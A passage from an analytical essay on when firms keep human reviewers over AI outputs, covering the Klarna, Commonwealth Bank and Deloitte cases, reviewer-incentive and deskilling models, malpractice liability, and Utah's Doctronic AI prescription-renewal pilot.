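The firm could also say nothing about its use of AI. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed it. Suppose customers' trust falls by 18% if the firm discloses its use of AI and by 30% if it is exposed. A cynical firm would then expect to lose less trust by staying silent, as long as the chance of exposure is below 60%. A human reviewer makes silence easier, because the work can go out under a person's name and few customers will ask who drafted it.

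### Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the usual example of a firm that replaced people with AI and regretted it. In early 2024, OpenAI, which supplied the model, reported that Klarna's assistant had handled two-thirds of the company's customer service chats in its first month, was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, and matched them on customer satisfaction. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and ended up with "lower quality", and that customers must always be able to reach a human.

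Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that the new scheme had two freelance agents at that point, and that a spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first". By November, according to Customer Experience Dive, Klarna claimed the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

Klarna's customer service and operations costs rose from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later. But its active users grew by 32% over the same period, to 114 million, so the cost per user fell by about 10%. If Klarna had put people back in charge of most enquiries, its cost per user would probably have risen.

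Siemiatkowski blamed poor quality, and Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, agreed. She told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and a bot that could not handle complicated questions. Klarna maintains that satisfaction did not fall. Both could be true if the bot answers the easy questions and people get the hard ones, since equal average scores would then be weak evidence that the bot handles the same question as well as a person does. When the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the bot, he found that it repeated text from documents and quickly passed him on to a person.

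Staff pressure probably mattered little. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that outside companies employed the agents, and he later said they had moved to other work, but Leggett says Klarna laid off representatives with institutional knowledge. Customer Experience Dive reports that in February 2026 Siemiatkowski recalled public anger over the 2024 announcement, because people thought Klarna was laying people off. Customers who objected to the job losses may not have cared who answered their own questions.

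By July 2026 Klarna had settled on using AI for routine contacts and people for complex or sensitive ones, according to Wilson (2026), *Klarna's AI Customer Service Roadmap*. This is weak evidence that customers reward firms for human review, because Klarna's agents don't check the bot's answers. They are an alternative for customers who want to deal with a person.

### Commonwealth Bank and Deloitte

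In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant when it decided the 45 roles were not needed.

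The bank had overestimated how much the bot would save, and the union made it admit this. Customers may have waited longer on the phone, but nothing in the bank's explanation suggests it feared losing them. Without a union, the bank might have quietly hired replacements once the queues grew, or left people waiting. It announced a partnership with OpenAI in the same month it reversed the cuts, so it had not turned against AI.

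Deloitte Australia's case is different because people were involved throughout. The consultancy charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report on the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report came out in July 2025, and soon afterwards Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the government published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

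Nobody returned to work at Deloitte as a result. The firm had sold the report as expert work, and an outsider exposed the errors and, in effect, the use of AI. Exposure by someone else reduced trust the most in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. The department said that the corrections did not change the report's recommendations, so the refund was mostly a penalty for careless errors that anyone could have found with a library catalogue. A subtler mistake in the analysis might have gone unnoticed.

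A broader survey also suggests that firms bring people back mainly because of performance. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* reports on a poll of 2,000 American hiring managers by the staffing company Robert Half. About a third (32%) said their organisation had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. Of those managers, 40% cited knowledge or context that AI could not replace, 38% a greater need for oversight or quality control than they had expected, and 35% disappointing productivity. Customers' objections were not among the three most common reasons, but managers may describe a customer problem as a quality problem, so the survey doesn't rule out a role for reputation. Robert Half also has an interest in the results, because it earns money when firms hire.

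### Where the preference fades and where it lasts

If customers dislike AI only because it is new, R will shrink whatever happens to the error rate. Luo and colleagues found that the drop in purchases was smaller among customers who had used AI before, but Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. In an article published by the University of Arizona, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common and perhaps more reliable.

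Comparing frequent users with other people at one moment can't settle that, because attitudes may depend on what everybody else considers normal. More experience could also make attitudes worse. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* lost confidence in the model after watching it work, and a customer who uses a chatbot every week has more chances to see it fail. Familiarity probably helps most with tasks simple enough that the machine rarely makes a visible mistake.

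Firms' behaviour roughly fits this. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*, Ingka Group, which runs most Ikea stores, introduced a chatbot that can handle about 47% of customer enquiries. Instead of cutting around 8,500 jobs, it retrained many of the staff as interior design advisers. Its design business brought in €1.3 billion in 2024. The company evidently thought customers would accept a machine for routine questions but still want a person to help plan a room. However, the advisers sell furniture and do not supervise the chatbot.

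Siemiatkowski expects a similar split. According to Customer Experience Dive, he told the podcast host Harry Stebbings that AI will be the cheap service everyone gets, and compared human service to artisan furniture, which people came to appreciate once factories made cheap furniture. In Semafor's *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future*, he predicts that customers may pay a premium for a real person. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that he also expects to keep the staff who deal with large business partners such as Nike. He has an interest in promoting this view, and Klarna has yet to show that many customers will pay for human service. If he is right, firms will keep people for customers whose business is worth a lot of money and use AI for those with small insurance claims.

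### Why the appearance of review is enough

Customers rarely see a reviewer at work. An insurance customer gets a letter or a payment that looks the same whether an adjuster spent twenty minutes on the file or two seconds. AI has made it harder to tell, because polished work used to be some evidence that a skilled person had done it.

*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study by Galdin and Silbert of an online labour market around the time large language models arrived. A well-written application became a much weaker predictor of whether an employer would consider the applicant. Even before, it only weakly predicted whether the applicant would complete the job, and afterwards it barely did. Galdin and Silbert estimate that, without this signal, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. A customer choosing an accountant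 has the same difficulty judging ability as these employers, who were hiring freelancers.

A firm can therefore earn R from a nominal reviewer. Suppose advertising human review brings in $50,000 a year whether or not the review is any good. A careful reviewer costs $100,000 and prevents $60,000 of errors, so the firm gains $10,000. A reviewer who approves everything prevents no errors but costs only $20,000, because the job takes a fraction of the time, so the firm gains $30,000. This gives the firm a reason to choose the nominal reviewer, even though the careful one would also be profitable.

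The risk of exposure, however, favors careful review. If a newspaper report that nobody read the files would cost the firm $200,000, the careful reviewer would be the better choice whenever the yearly chance of exposure was above 10%. Deloitte's invented references were easy for outsiders to find, but it would be much harder for them to notice that an insurer's adjusters never disagree with the software, unless a regulator or former employee revealed it.

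### A promise to pay as a sign of competence

A firm with capable reviewers needs to prove their skill in a way that a firm with reviewers in name only can't cheaply copy. Bauer argues that a promise to pay for failures can do this. The promise costs a firm little if its reviewers catch the AI's mistakes and a lot if they don't, so customers can infer from it a skill that they can't see.

In Bauer's *Three Ceilings* (2026), the expected cost of the promise on one job is

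C = θπ(1 − ρ)L

Here L is the sum promised, not the average loss per error in the retention condition. π is the probability that the AI fails, ρ is the probability that a person rescues the job when it does, and θ is the probability that the customer can prove a failure. Suppose the AI fails on 10% of jobs, customers can prove half of the failures, and the firm promises $10,000. If its staff rescue 60% of the failed jobs, the promise costs an average of $200 per job. If they rescue only 10%, it costs $450. When customers will pay $300 more per job for the promise, a firm with the higher rescue rate gains $100 per job by making it, while a firm with the lower rate would lose $150.

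The promise has to be large to work. If a failure costs the customer $5,000 but the customer can prove it only half the time, a $5,000 promise covers only half of the expected loss. Full compensation requires a promise of v/θ, or $10,000 in this case, where v is the customer's loss and θ is the probability that the customer can prove the failure.

Courts may refuse to enforce the $10,000 promise. Many legal systems strike down or reduce a payment that looks like a penalty. Bauer takes American law to allow no more than roughly the actual loss. English law is more permissive between businesses, and he uses a range of 1.2 to 4 times the loss. The promise would therefore probably be unenforceable in the United States but might be enforced in England. The firm must also be able to pay. Customers would not take a small consultancy's promise of millions seriously if they expected the firm to go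 bankrupt.

Bauer thinks that AI makes the problem of proof harder over time. As models improve, he argues, the errors that remain are increasingly ones that different models share. A customer who checks the work with a similar model will then miss the same mistakes. He writes this as

θ_eff = θ₀(1 − ξκ)

where θ₀ is the chance of proving a failure when the checker's errors are independent, κ is the share of the AI's errors that are common to many models, and ξ is how far the checker shares those blind spots. With θ₀ at 0.85, ξ at 0.4 and every remaining error common, the chance of proof falls to 0.51, and the firm has to promise almost twice the customer's loss.

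Insurance exclusions weaken a firm's promise, because a firm without cover has less money to back it. Bauer examines 24 combinations of service and jurisdiction. With insurance, the promise still separates good firms from bad ones in 12 of them when ξ is 0.4, but after the generative AI exclusions of January 2026, it does so in 4. His calculation assumes that the exclusions apply to the firm's cover, and the filing data do not show how often they do.

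Both works are theoretical working papers by Bauer, who declares that he founded a compliance advisory firm and sells a book that draws on them. He says his calibration illustrates the model and does not estimate the causal effects of the law, so the 12 and the 4 depend on parameters he chose. Neither paper tests whether customers notice liability terms. Consumers rarely read them, which makes the argument more plausible for a company hiring an auditor than for someone buying pet insurance.

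Where the promise can't be large enough, Bauer suggests raising θ instead, by keeping logs and audit trails that make failures easier to prove. These records would also help a customer find out whether the reviewer had done anything, so a firm that has reviewers in name only has good reason not to offer them.

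## What happens to the case for a reviewer as AI errors become rare?

Firms can also use the logs that let customers prove an AI's failures to measure how often the AI fails. If that rate keeps falling, a reviewer will have fewer errors to catch and less blame to take, and at some point may no longer be worth the money.

In an invented example, a firm decides 100,000 cases a year and loses an average of $2,000 on each wrong decision. Its reviewers catch half of the AI's errors but turn 0.1% of its correct outputs into wrong ones. Having reviewers also shifts 20% of the remaining loss from the firm to others. The reviewers cost $2 million a year, or $20 a case.

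| AI error rate | Errors without review | Errors after review | Accuracy gain, A | Blame gain, B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 2,595 | $4.81 million | $1.04 million | $5.85 million |
| 1% | 1,000 | 599 | $0.80 million | $0.24 million | $1.04 million |
| 0.1% | 100 | 150 | −$0.10 million | $0.06 million | −$0.04 million |

At an error rate of 5%, the reviewers bring in almost three times what they cost. At 1%, they bring in about half of what they cost. At 0.1%, they make the decisions worse, because they correct 50 errors and spoil 100 good outputs. If the firm considers only accuracy and blame, it should keep these reviewers only while the AI is wrong in more than about 1.8% of cases.

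Better reviewers wouldn't change this much. Adding the formulas for A and B gives

A + B = nL[p − (1 − s)e]

which can never exceed nLp, the cost of the AI's errors if nobody checks anything. At an error rate of 0.1%, nLp is $200,000. Reviewers who caught every error and spoiled nothing would still cost ten times what they saved.

As AI errors become rarer, a firm may switch to reviewers who check nothing before it gives up review altogether. Suppose the firm could pay $200,000 a year for people who approve everything, and that they would also shift 20% of the loss away from the firm, but only while outsiders believe that they check. Careful reviewers are then the most profitable choice when the AI is wrong in more than about 2.4% of cases. Between 0.5% and 2.4%, the firm does best with people who approve everything, and below 0.5% it does best with no reviewers.

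The insurance gain, I, and the revenue gain, R, need not shrink as errors become rare. Suppose a hospital's malpractice policy covers only readings that a physician has signed, and the hospital values that cover at $3 million a year. Paying physicians $2 million a year to review the readings then makes sense whether the software's error rate is 5% or 0.1%. An insurer might drop the condition once the software has a good record. It has less reason to if it fears a single fault that affects thousands of hospitals, because a low average error rate doesn't rule that out.

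Fewer mistakes might not win back customers either. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people lost trust when they learned that someone had used AI, without seeing it make a mistake. But customers who punish only visible failures would do so less often. In the example, I and R together would have to reach about $2.04 million a year to justify the reviewers at an error rate of 0.1%.

### Paying people to look for errors they rarely find

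The example keeps the reviewers' wages and catch rate fixed while the AI improves, which favors keeping the reviewers. People check carefully only if they have a reason to, and they have less reason when errors are rare.

Suppose the firm can't see how hard a reviewer works, so it pays a bonus b for each decision that turns out to be correct. A reviewer who puts in effort x catches an error with probability q(x) and bears a cost k(x) in time and tedium. The decision is correct unless the AI errs and the reviewer misses it, so on each case the reviewer can expect

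b[1 − p(1 − q(x))] − k(x)

A little more effort raises the expected bonus by b·p·q′(x) and the cost by k′(x). The reviewer stops where the two are equal, so a firm that wants effort x has to set

b = k′(x) / (p·q′(x))

If the AI's error rate p falls tenfold, the firm must offer a bonus ten times as large to get the same effort from the reviewer. The firm wastes most of that money, because a reviewer who approves everything collects the bonus whenever the AI is right.

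Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School (2025) call this the human-AI contracting paradox. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work describes three ways a rational firm might respond. The firm could delay adopting the better AI, let the AI work without a reviewer and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people alert.

Suppose, for illustration, that q(x) = x and k(x) = x²/2 in dollars, so that catching half of the errors costs the reviewer 12.5 cents of effort per case. To get that effort, the firm must pay a bonus of $10 per correct decision when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, $50 at 1% and $500 at 0.1%.

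A fine would be much cheaper for the firm. Charging the reviewer $500 for each wrong decision gives the same incentive as the $500 bonus and costs the reviewer about 25 cents per case on average. But few employees would accept such a fine, and dismissal, the usual substitute, is a limited punishment. Personal liability works somewhat like a fine, so a licensed professional may stay attentive at error rates where an ordinary employee would not.

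Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. They show that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. They also prove that the payment grows without limit as p approaches zero under any rule that depends only on which answers were right. This general result is much milder, because it guarantees growth only in line with log(1/p) when reviewers don't mind risk. When the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, 1/p grows fiftyfold, while log(1/p) little more than doubles.

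Their proof also assumes that one payment rule must work at every error rate. A firm that knows how often its AI errs could set a rule to suit that rate. With the same invented costs and an error rate of 0.1%, it could offer about $825 for a batch of 1,000 decisions if every one is right. The reviewer would have a reason to make the same effort, at an average cost of about 50 cents per decision instead of $500. But the firm would have to find out whether all 1,000 decisions were right, which is what it hired the reviewer to do. Many reviewers would also dislike losing the payment over one mistake.

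Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The firm deliberately gives the reviewer a wrong output in a small share m of cases, where it already knows the right answer, and pays a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. The required bonus becomes

b = k′(x) / (m·q′(x))

If the firm plants errors in 5% of cases and pays reviewers a $10 bonus for each one they catch, they make the same effort as before, however good the AI is, and the bonuses cost 25 cents per case.

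Planting errors fails if reviewers can recognise them, because they then have no reason to check anything else. If reviewers only partly suspect which errors are planted, the method is weaker but still works. The hardest planted errors to recognise are mistakes the AI really made in the past, but a firm whose AI rarely errs has few of these. Yin and colleagues tested their method on simulated reviewers, and it still beat the alternatives when those reviewers responded to the bonus less strongly than the model assumed. But the simulated reviewers were all maximising their pay, and real adjusters may also get tired or resent being tricked.

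Planting wrong outputs makes it affordable to keep reviewers attentive, but it doesn't make their attention worth paying for. At an error rate of 0.1%, the firm in the example still has only $200,000 of real losses to prevent, and it would have planted about 98% of the wrong outputs its reviewers see.

The Wharton summary's more promising suggestion is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose the firm knew that all 100 of its remaining errors fell within 5% of its cases. The error rate there would be 2%, and the bonus per correct decision would fall from $500 to $25. Reviewing only those cases would cost $100,000 a year and bring in about $112,000 from accuracy and blame, so it would just pay for itself. This works only if the firm can identify those cases, and such a system misses the mistakes the AI makes confidently.

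Telling reviewers how good the AI is won't solve the problem either. It helps in Qi and Wang's model, where workers cut their effort too much because they overrate the AI. But in Bastani and Cachon's model, the reviewer already knows exactly how good the AI is and slacks off because of it.

### Losing the skill to check

Careful checking also takes skill, which people may lose if the AI does most of the work. Bainbridge and, more recently, Mitchell and colleagues call this an irony of automation. Overseers matter most in difficult and unusual cases, which are the ones a capable machine leaves them least prepared to handle.

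The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The review's search found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

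The result may have a cause other than the doctors' skill, because patients weren't assigned at random and the mix of patients could have changed. Bauer reports that the number of procedures nearly doubled over the period and that other researchers have disputed the causal reading in published letters. Bauer also reports that the journal issued a correction restoring an omitted variable, the reason for each patient's colonoscopy.

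A newer trial did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but afterwards they did no better or worse than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

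This weakens the case for a rapid loss of skill but doesn't refute it. The AI had no measurable effect on the experienced doctors while they used it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Their results are also uncertain enough to allow a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one, although the two studies counted different things. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

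Evidence from other fields is also mixed. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), airline pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. This is a bad sign for reviewers, whose work is mostly thinking. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) cite an experiment in which high-school students solved more problems with an unrestricted AI tutor but, after researchers took it away, scored below classmates who had never had one. Students failing to learn a skill is a different problem from experts losing it, but a firm that recruits reviewers trained with AI will face both.

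Bauer uses a model by Singh and colleagues to ask how much work people must keep doing to hold their skill steady. Let h be the share of the work in which they stay actively involved, π the AI's failure rate, φ the rate at which people learn from failures and γ the rate at which they forget. Skill grows by φπh, because people learn only when they are involved and the AI fails. It fades by γ(1 − h), because people forget while the AI works without them. Setting the two equal gives

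h = γ / (φπ + γ)

As the AI's failure rate π falls, the required share of cases with human involvement, h, rises. Bauer's illustrative values for radiology are a failure rate of 10%, φ = 0.40 and γ = 0.45, which make h about 92%. For software development, with a failure rate of 30%, h is about 75%. If the radiology software failed only 1% of the time, the formula would require radiologists to be involved in 99% of cases, so the hospital would save almost none of the time it had hoped to.

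Bauer chose a high forgetting rate for radiology partly because of the disputed Polish study, but halving that rate lowers h only from 92% to 85%. A bigger weakness is the assumption that people learn nothing from a case the AI gets right. A radiologist who reads a scan alone and then sees that the software agrees has surely had some practice. Bauer calculates that if people learn half as much from a correct output as from a failure, h falls to 67%. As long as they learn less from correct outputs than from failures, better AI still raises the share of work that people must do.

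Singh and colleagues mention that firms can preserve skill through AI-free settings or by requiring people to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it. These measures raise W, and the firm may not get the benefit, because skilled reviewers can move to another employer. In their model, a firm whose workers can't leave pays for skill only so that people can take over when the AI fails. A more reliable AI makes that less necessary, but people build skill best by working with an AI that mostly works and sometimes fails, so the firm may keep them most involved when reliability is moderate.

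When workers can move between firms, a firm may also keep people involved to attract workers, who prefer jobs that build skill. The retention condition leaves out this reason, which favours keeping the most skilled of the workers who are still less productive than the AI, because extra skill is worth most to them. A firm could attract them by giving them interesting work of their own, without having them review anything.

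Firms could instead buy a better automated checker. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* argues that such a checker can substitute for human expertise because it could supply some of the information an expert adds. Naito objects that someone has to verify the checker too. His objection matters most where a person has to answer for the result.

### What could offset the decline

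As AI gets better and cheaper, firms will probably use it for more cases. Naito points out that the number of failures rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. If the firm in the example handled ten times as many cases with a tenth of the error rate, it would have as many errors as before.

Higher volume means more errors in total, but it doesn't strengthen the case for reviewing every decision, because the cost of review grows with volume too. Reviewing one case costs $20. At an error rate of 0.1%, the AI's errors cost an average of $2 per case, whether the firm decides a thousand cases or a billion. Higher volume does help justify oversight whose cost stays roughly fixed, such as a small team that audits samples or looks for patterns in complaints.

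More work can also overwhelm a firm's existing reviewers. Naito reports that patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI drafting. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers prevents overload for only 2.6 years. Naito restricts his argument to institutions where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices and courts. Hospitals and lenders have more control over their caseloads.

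Larger stakes are a better reason to keep reviewers, but only if a missed error costs more than a spoiled output. In the example, both cost $2,000, and at an error rate of 0.1%, raising both costs equally makes the reviewers' net effect more negative. If a spoiled output still costs $2,000, because somebody notices and corrects it, the reviewers are worth their $2 million once a missed error costs about $44,000, leaving blame aside. Few insurance claims for spoiled food come near that, but a misread cancer scan or a mistake on a large business loan easily could. If firms respond to better AI by trusting it with bigger decisions, the average loss, L, could rise as p falls.

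Errors may also be concentrated in short periods. An AI with an average error rate of 0.1% might be wrong 0.05% of the time in 51 weeks of the year and 2.6% of the time in the remaining week, perhaps after a faulty update. Reviewers would be worth having in the bad week, but nobody knows in advance which week that will be.

Checking a small sample of cases would usually reveal a correlated failure. The firm decides about 1,900 cases a week. If reviewers check 100 of them and catch half the errors they see, they have a 73% chance of finding at least one error in the bad week and a 2.5% chance in a normal one. At $20 per case, this costs $104,000 a year, about a twentieth of the cost of full review. Correlated failures are therefore a good reason to keep somebody who can notice a problem and stop the system, but a weak reason to have people approve every decision.

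The errors that remain may be harder to see, which lowers the catch rate and makes the reviewer worth less. A lower catch rate can also mislead the firm about its AI because, as Naito observes, institutions respond to the errors they detect rather than the errors that occur. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 errors a year. Reviewers who catch half of them report 500. If the errors become subtler and reviewers catch only a tenth, they report 100. The firm may conclude that its AI has improved by 80%, when it still makes 1,000 errors and 900 now get through instead of 500. The firm would then dismiss its reviewers because of an improvement that never happened. It could avoid this mistake by comparing a random sample of decisions with what eventually happened, at least where the right answer becomes known.

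### When overruling the AI becomes the careless act

As AI improves, keeping a human reviewer could also expose a firm to more blame instead of less. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), the law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau argue that once software is demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosis, American malpractice law will come to require its use.

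Once a clearly better diagnostic tool is available, they reason, failing to use it starts to look negligent. A doctor who overrules the tool has a similar problem, because if the patient is harmed, a jury will want to know why the doctor rejected the more accurate opinion. Doctors and hospitals would learn that agreeing with the machine is legally safer, and would come under growing pressure to leave diagnosis to it.

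In the example, this matters most when the AI is very accurate. At an error rate of 0.1%, reviewers introduce 100 of the 150 errors left after review by overruling correct outputs. Suppose the firm can no longer shift any of the loss on those 100 errors and pays 50% more in damages for each, because the claimant can show that the firm had the right answer and discarded it. The combined value of accuracy and blame then drops from −$0.04 million to about −$0.18 million.

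Courts have reasoned like this before. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although most tugs did not carry them. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors excused a radiologist more readily when they knew that the AI often raised false alarms, but a radiologist using a more accurate AI would not have that defence.

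Other legal scholars see the law pushing the opposite way, at least for now. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) point out in JAMA that malpractice law protects doctors who follow standard care. A doctor who harms a patient by following an AI's unusual recommendation risks liability, while one who ignores it and gives the standard treatment is usually safe. The law therefore encourages doctors to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. If following the AI becomes standard care, the same rule will protect doctors who follow it, and Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau's prediction will come true more slowly.

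Custom might take a long time to change, because courts usually defer to it more in medicine than in other industries. But in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's highest court held eye doctors liable for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people her age.

An AI can be better on average and still be wrong about a particular patient. A sensible court would accept that a radiologist may overrule the software because of information it lacks, such as a recent operation. Negligence law would then penalise only doctors who overrule the AI without a good reason. Having to justify each disagreement would still push doctors towards agreeing with the AI.

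Hospitals could still keep their doctors under this argument. If the law punishes doctors only for overruling the machine, one who always agrees with it is safe from liability, and the hospital can retain that doctor for the sake of the insurer or the patients. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau worry more about losing human judgement than about losing jobs. They warn that medical databases would gradually fill with machine-made diagnoses that doctors could not easily audit, and they propose changing the standard of care so that the law requires meaningful participation by physicians.

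That requirement might make patients' care worse. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner, so keeping doctors involved could cause misdiagnoses that the software alone would have avoided. Defenders of the requirement can reply that somebody must still be able to tell when the software has started to go wrong. But a doctor who signs whatever the software produces would lose that ability, according to Bauer's formula. Requiring doctors to read some scans themselves would preserve more of it, but would cost the hospital much more.

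## What happens when the AI's maker or operator accepts liability?

A hospital has less reason to pay a doctor to check its software if the company that made the software pays for the mistakes. Suppose the maker bears a share t of the loss from each error. The hospital's own loss per error falls from L to (1 − t)L, so the accuracy and blame gains shrink in proportion, and the retention condition becomes

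(1 − t)(A + B) + I + R > W

The hypothetical firm's reviewers cost $2 million a year and brought in $5.85 million when its AI was wrong in 5% of cases. If the AI's maker paid 80% of every loss, the reviewers would bring in only $1.17 million, so the firm would dismiss them.

The maker would lose money by this, because without the reviewers 2,405 more errors get through each year, and its share of their cost is about $3.8 million. It would do better to spend $2 million on reviewers itself, or to promise compensation only to customers who check the output. Whoever takes on liability for the errors also tends to take on the decision about reviewers, and has to weigh the cost of reviewers against the cost of errors.

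### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, an American health technology company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for patients in Utah. The patient proves who they are and photographs the label on their medicine. The system compares the label with pharmacy records, asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It covers about 190 common drugs, excludes controlled substances, and can't start a treatment or change a dose. The company charges $4 per renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

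State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived those requirements and that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The waiver comes from a state office that grants companies temporary exemptions so that it can test their AI. The agreement, which all parties had signed by 24 October 2025, lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to another 12.

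The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every renewal afterwards. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Two news accounts describe the phases differently, and the signed text supports neither. Becker's Hospital Review reported that physicians would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would mean far more checking, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample.

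It is unclear who would pay for a mistake by Doctronic's AI. Becker's Hospital Review says the company has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician. But in May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's terms of service told patients it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed one drug every month would have paid $24 in six months, so the cap would have been $200 even if a wrong renewal had caused a stroke.

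If a court had enforced these terms, the malpractice policy would have had almost nothing to cover. The state office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for the pilot's renewals, because the AI was in effect making the kind of judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company bears the responsibility a signing doctor normally would, mostly because no one has asked them to decide.

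Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division also promises not to discipline a Doctronic clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. In the later phases, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never considered it. The promise covers only discipline by the state, and patients can still sue. Unless the company or its insurer pays on their behalf, the doctor could face a lawsuit over a decision they never saw, which is close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

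### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

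For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals. The first physician questioned about 65 of them, and about 22 were still in doubt after the second physician's review. The AI passed the other 280 requests to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in about 87 of them.

Agreement is a generous measure of accuracy here. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, although the state has started an independent review. The physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they were unlikely to notice anything it had failed to ask about. The 97% figure cannot be lower than the 91%, because a renewal counts as appropriate if either physician approves it. If the second physicians were right, about two thirds of the first physicians' queries were false alarms.

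The safety record has a similar limit. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that disagreements between the AI and the physicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But a physician had approved every renewal, so the record doesn't show what would have happened without that approval.

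Reviewers help most when they know something the software doesn't, and Doctronic's reviewers may not. The AI checks a record of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed to the patient, but that record lacks the laboratory results and doctors' notes that might show failing kidneys. The state office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain the patient's full medical file or arrange a free video visit. It instead recommended that the company encourage patients to agree to one of these, because more than a fifth of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and a strict rule might shut many of them out.

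The office also argued that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. In many clinics, a covering clinician works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. If the office is right, Doctronic's AI is partly replacing people who already did little reviewing. The office admitted that the comparison isn't a complete defence, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a pharmacist may remember them.

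In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. It disputed that renewals are routine, arguing that each refill requires a physician to reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. It also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

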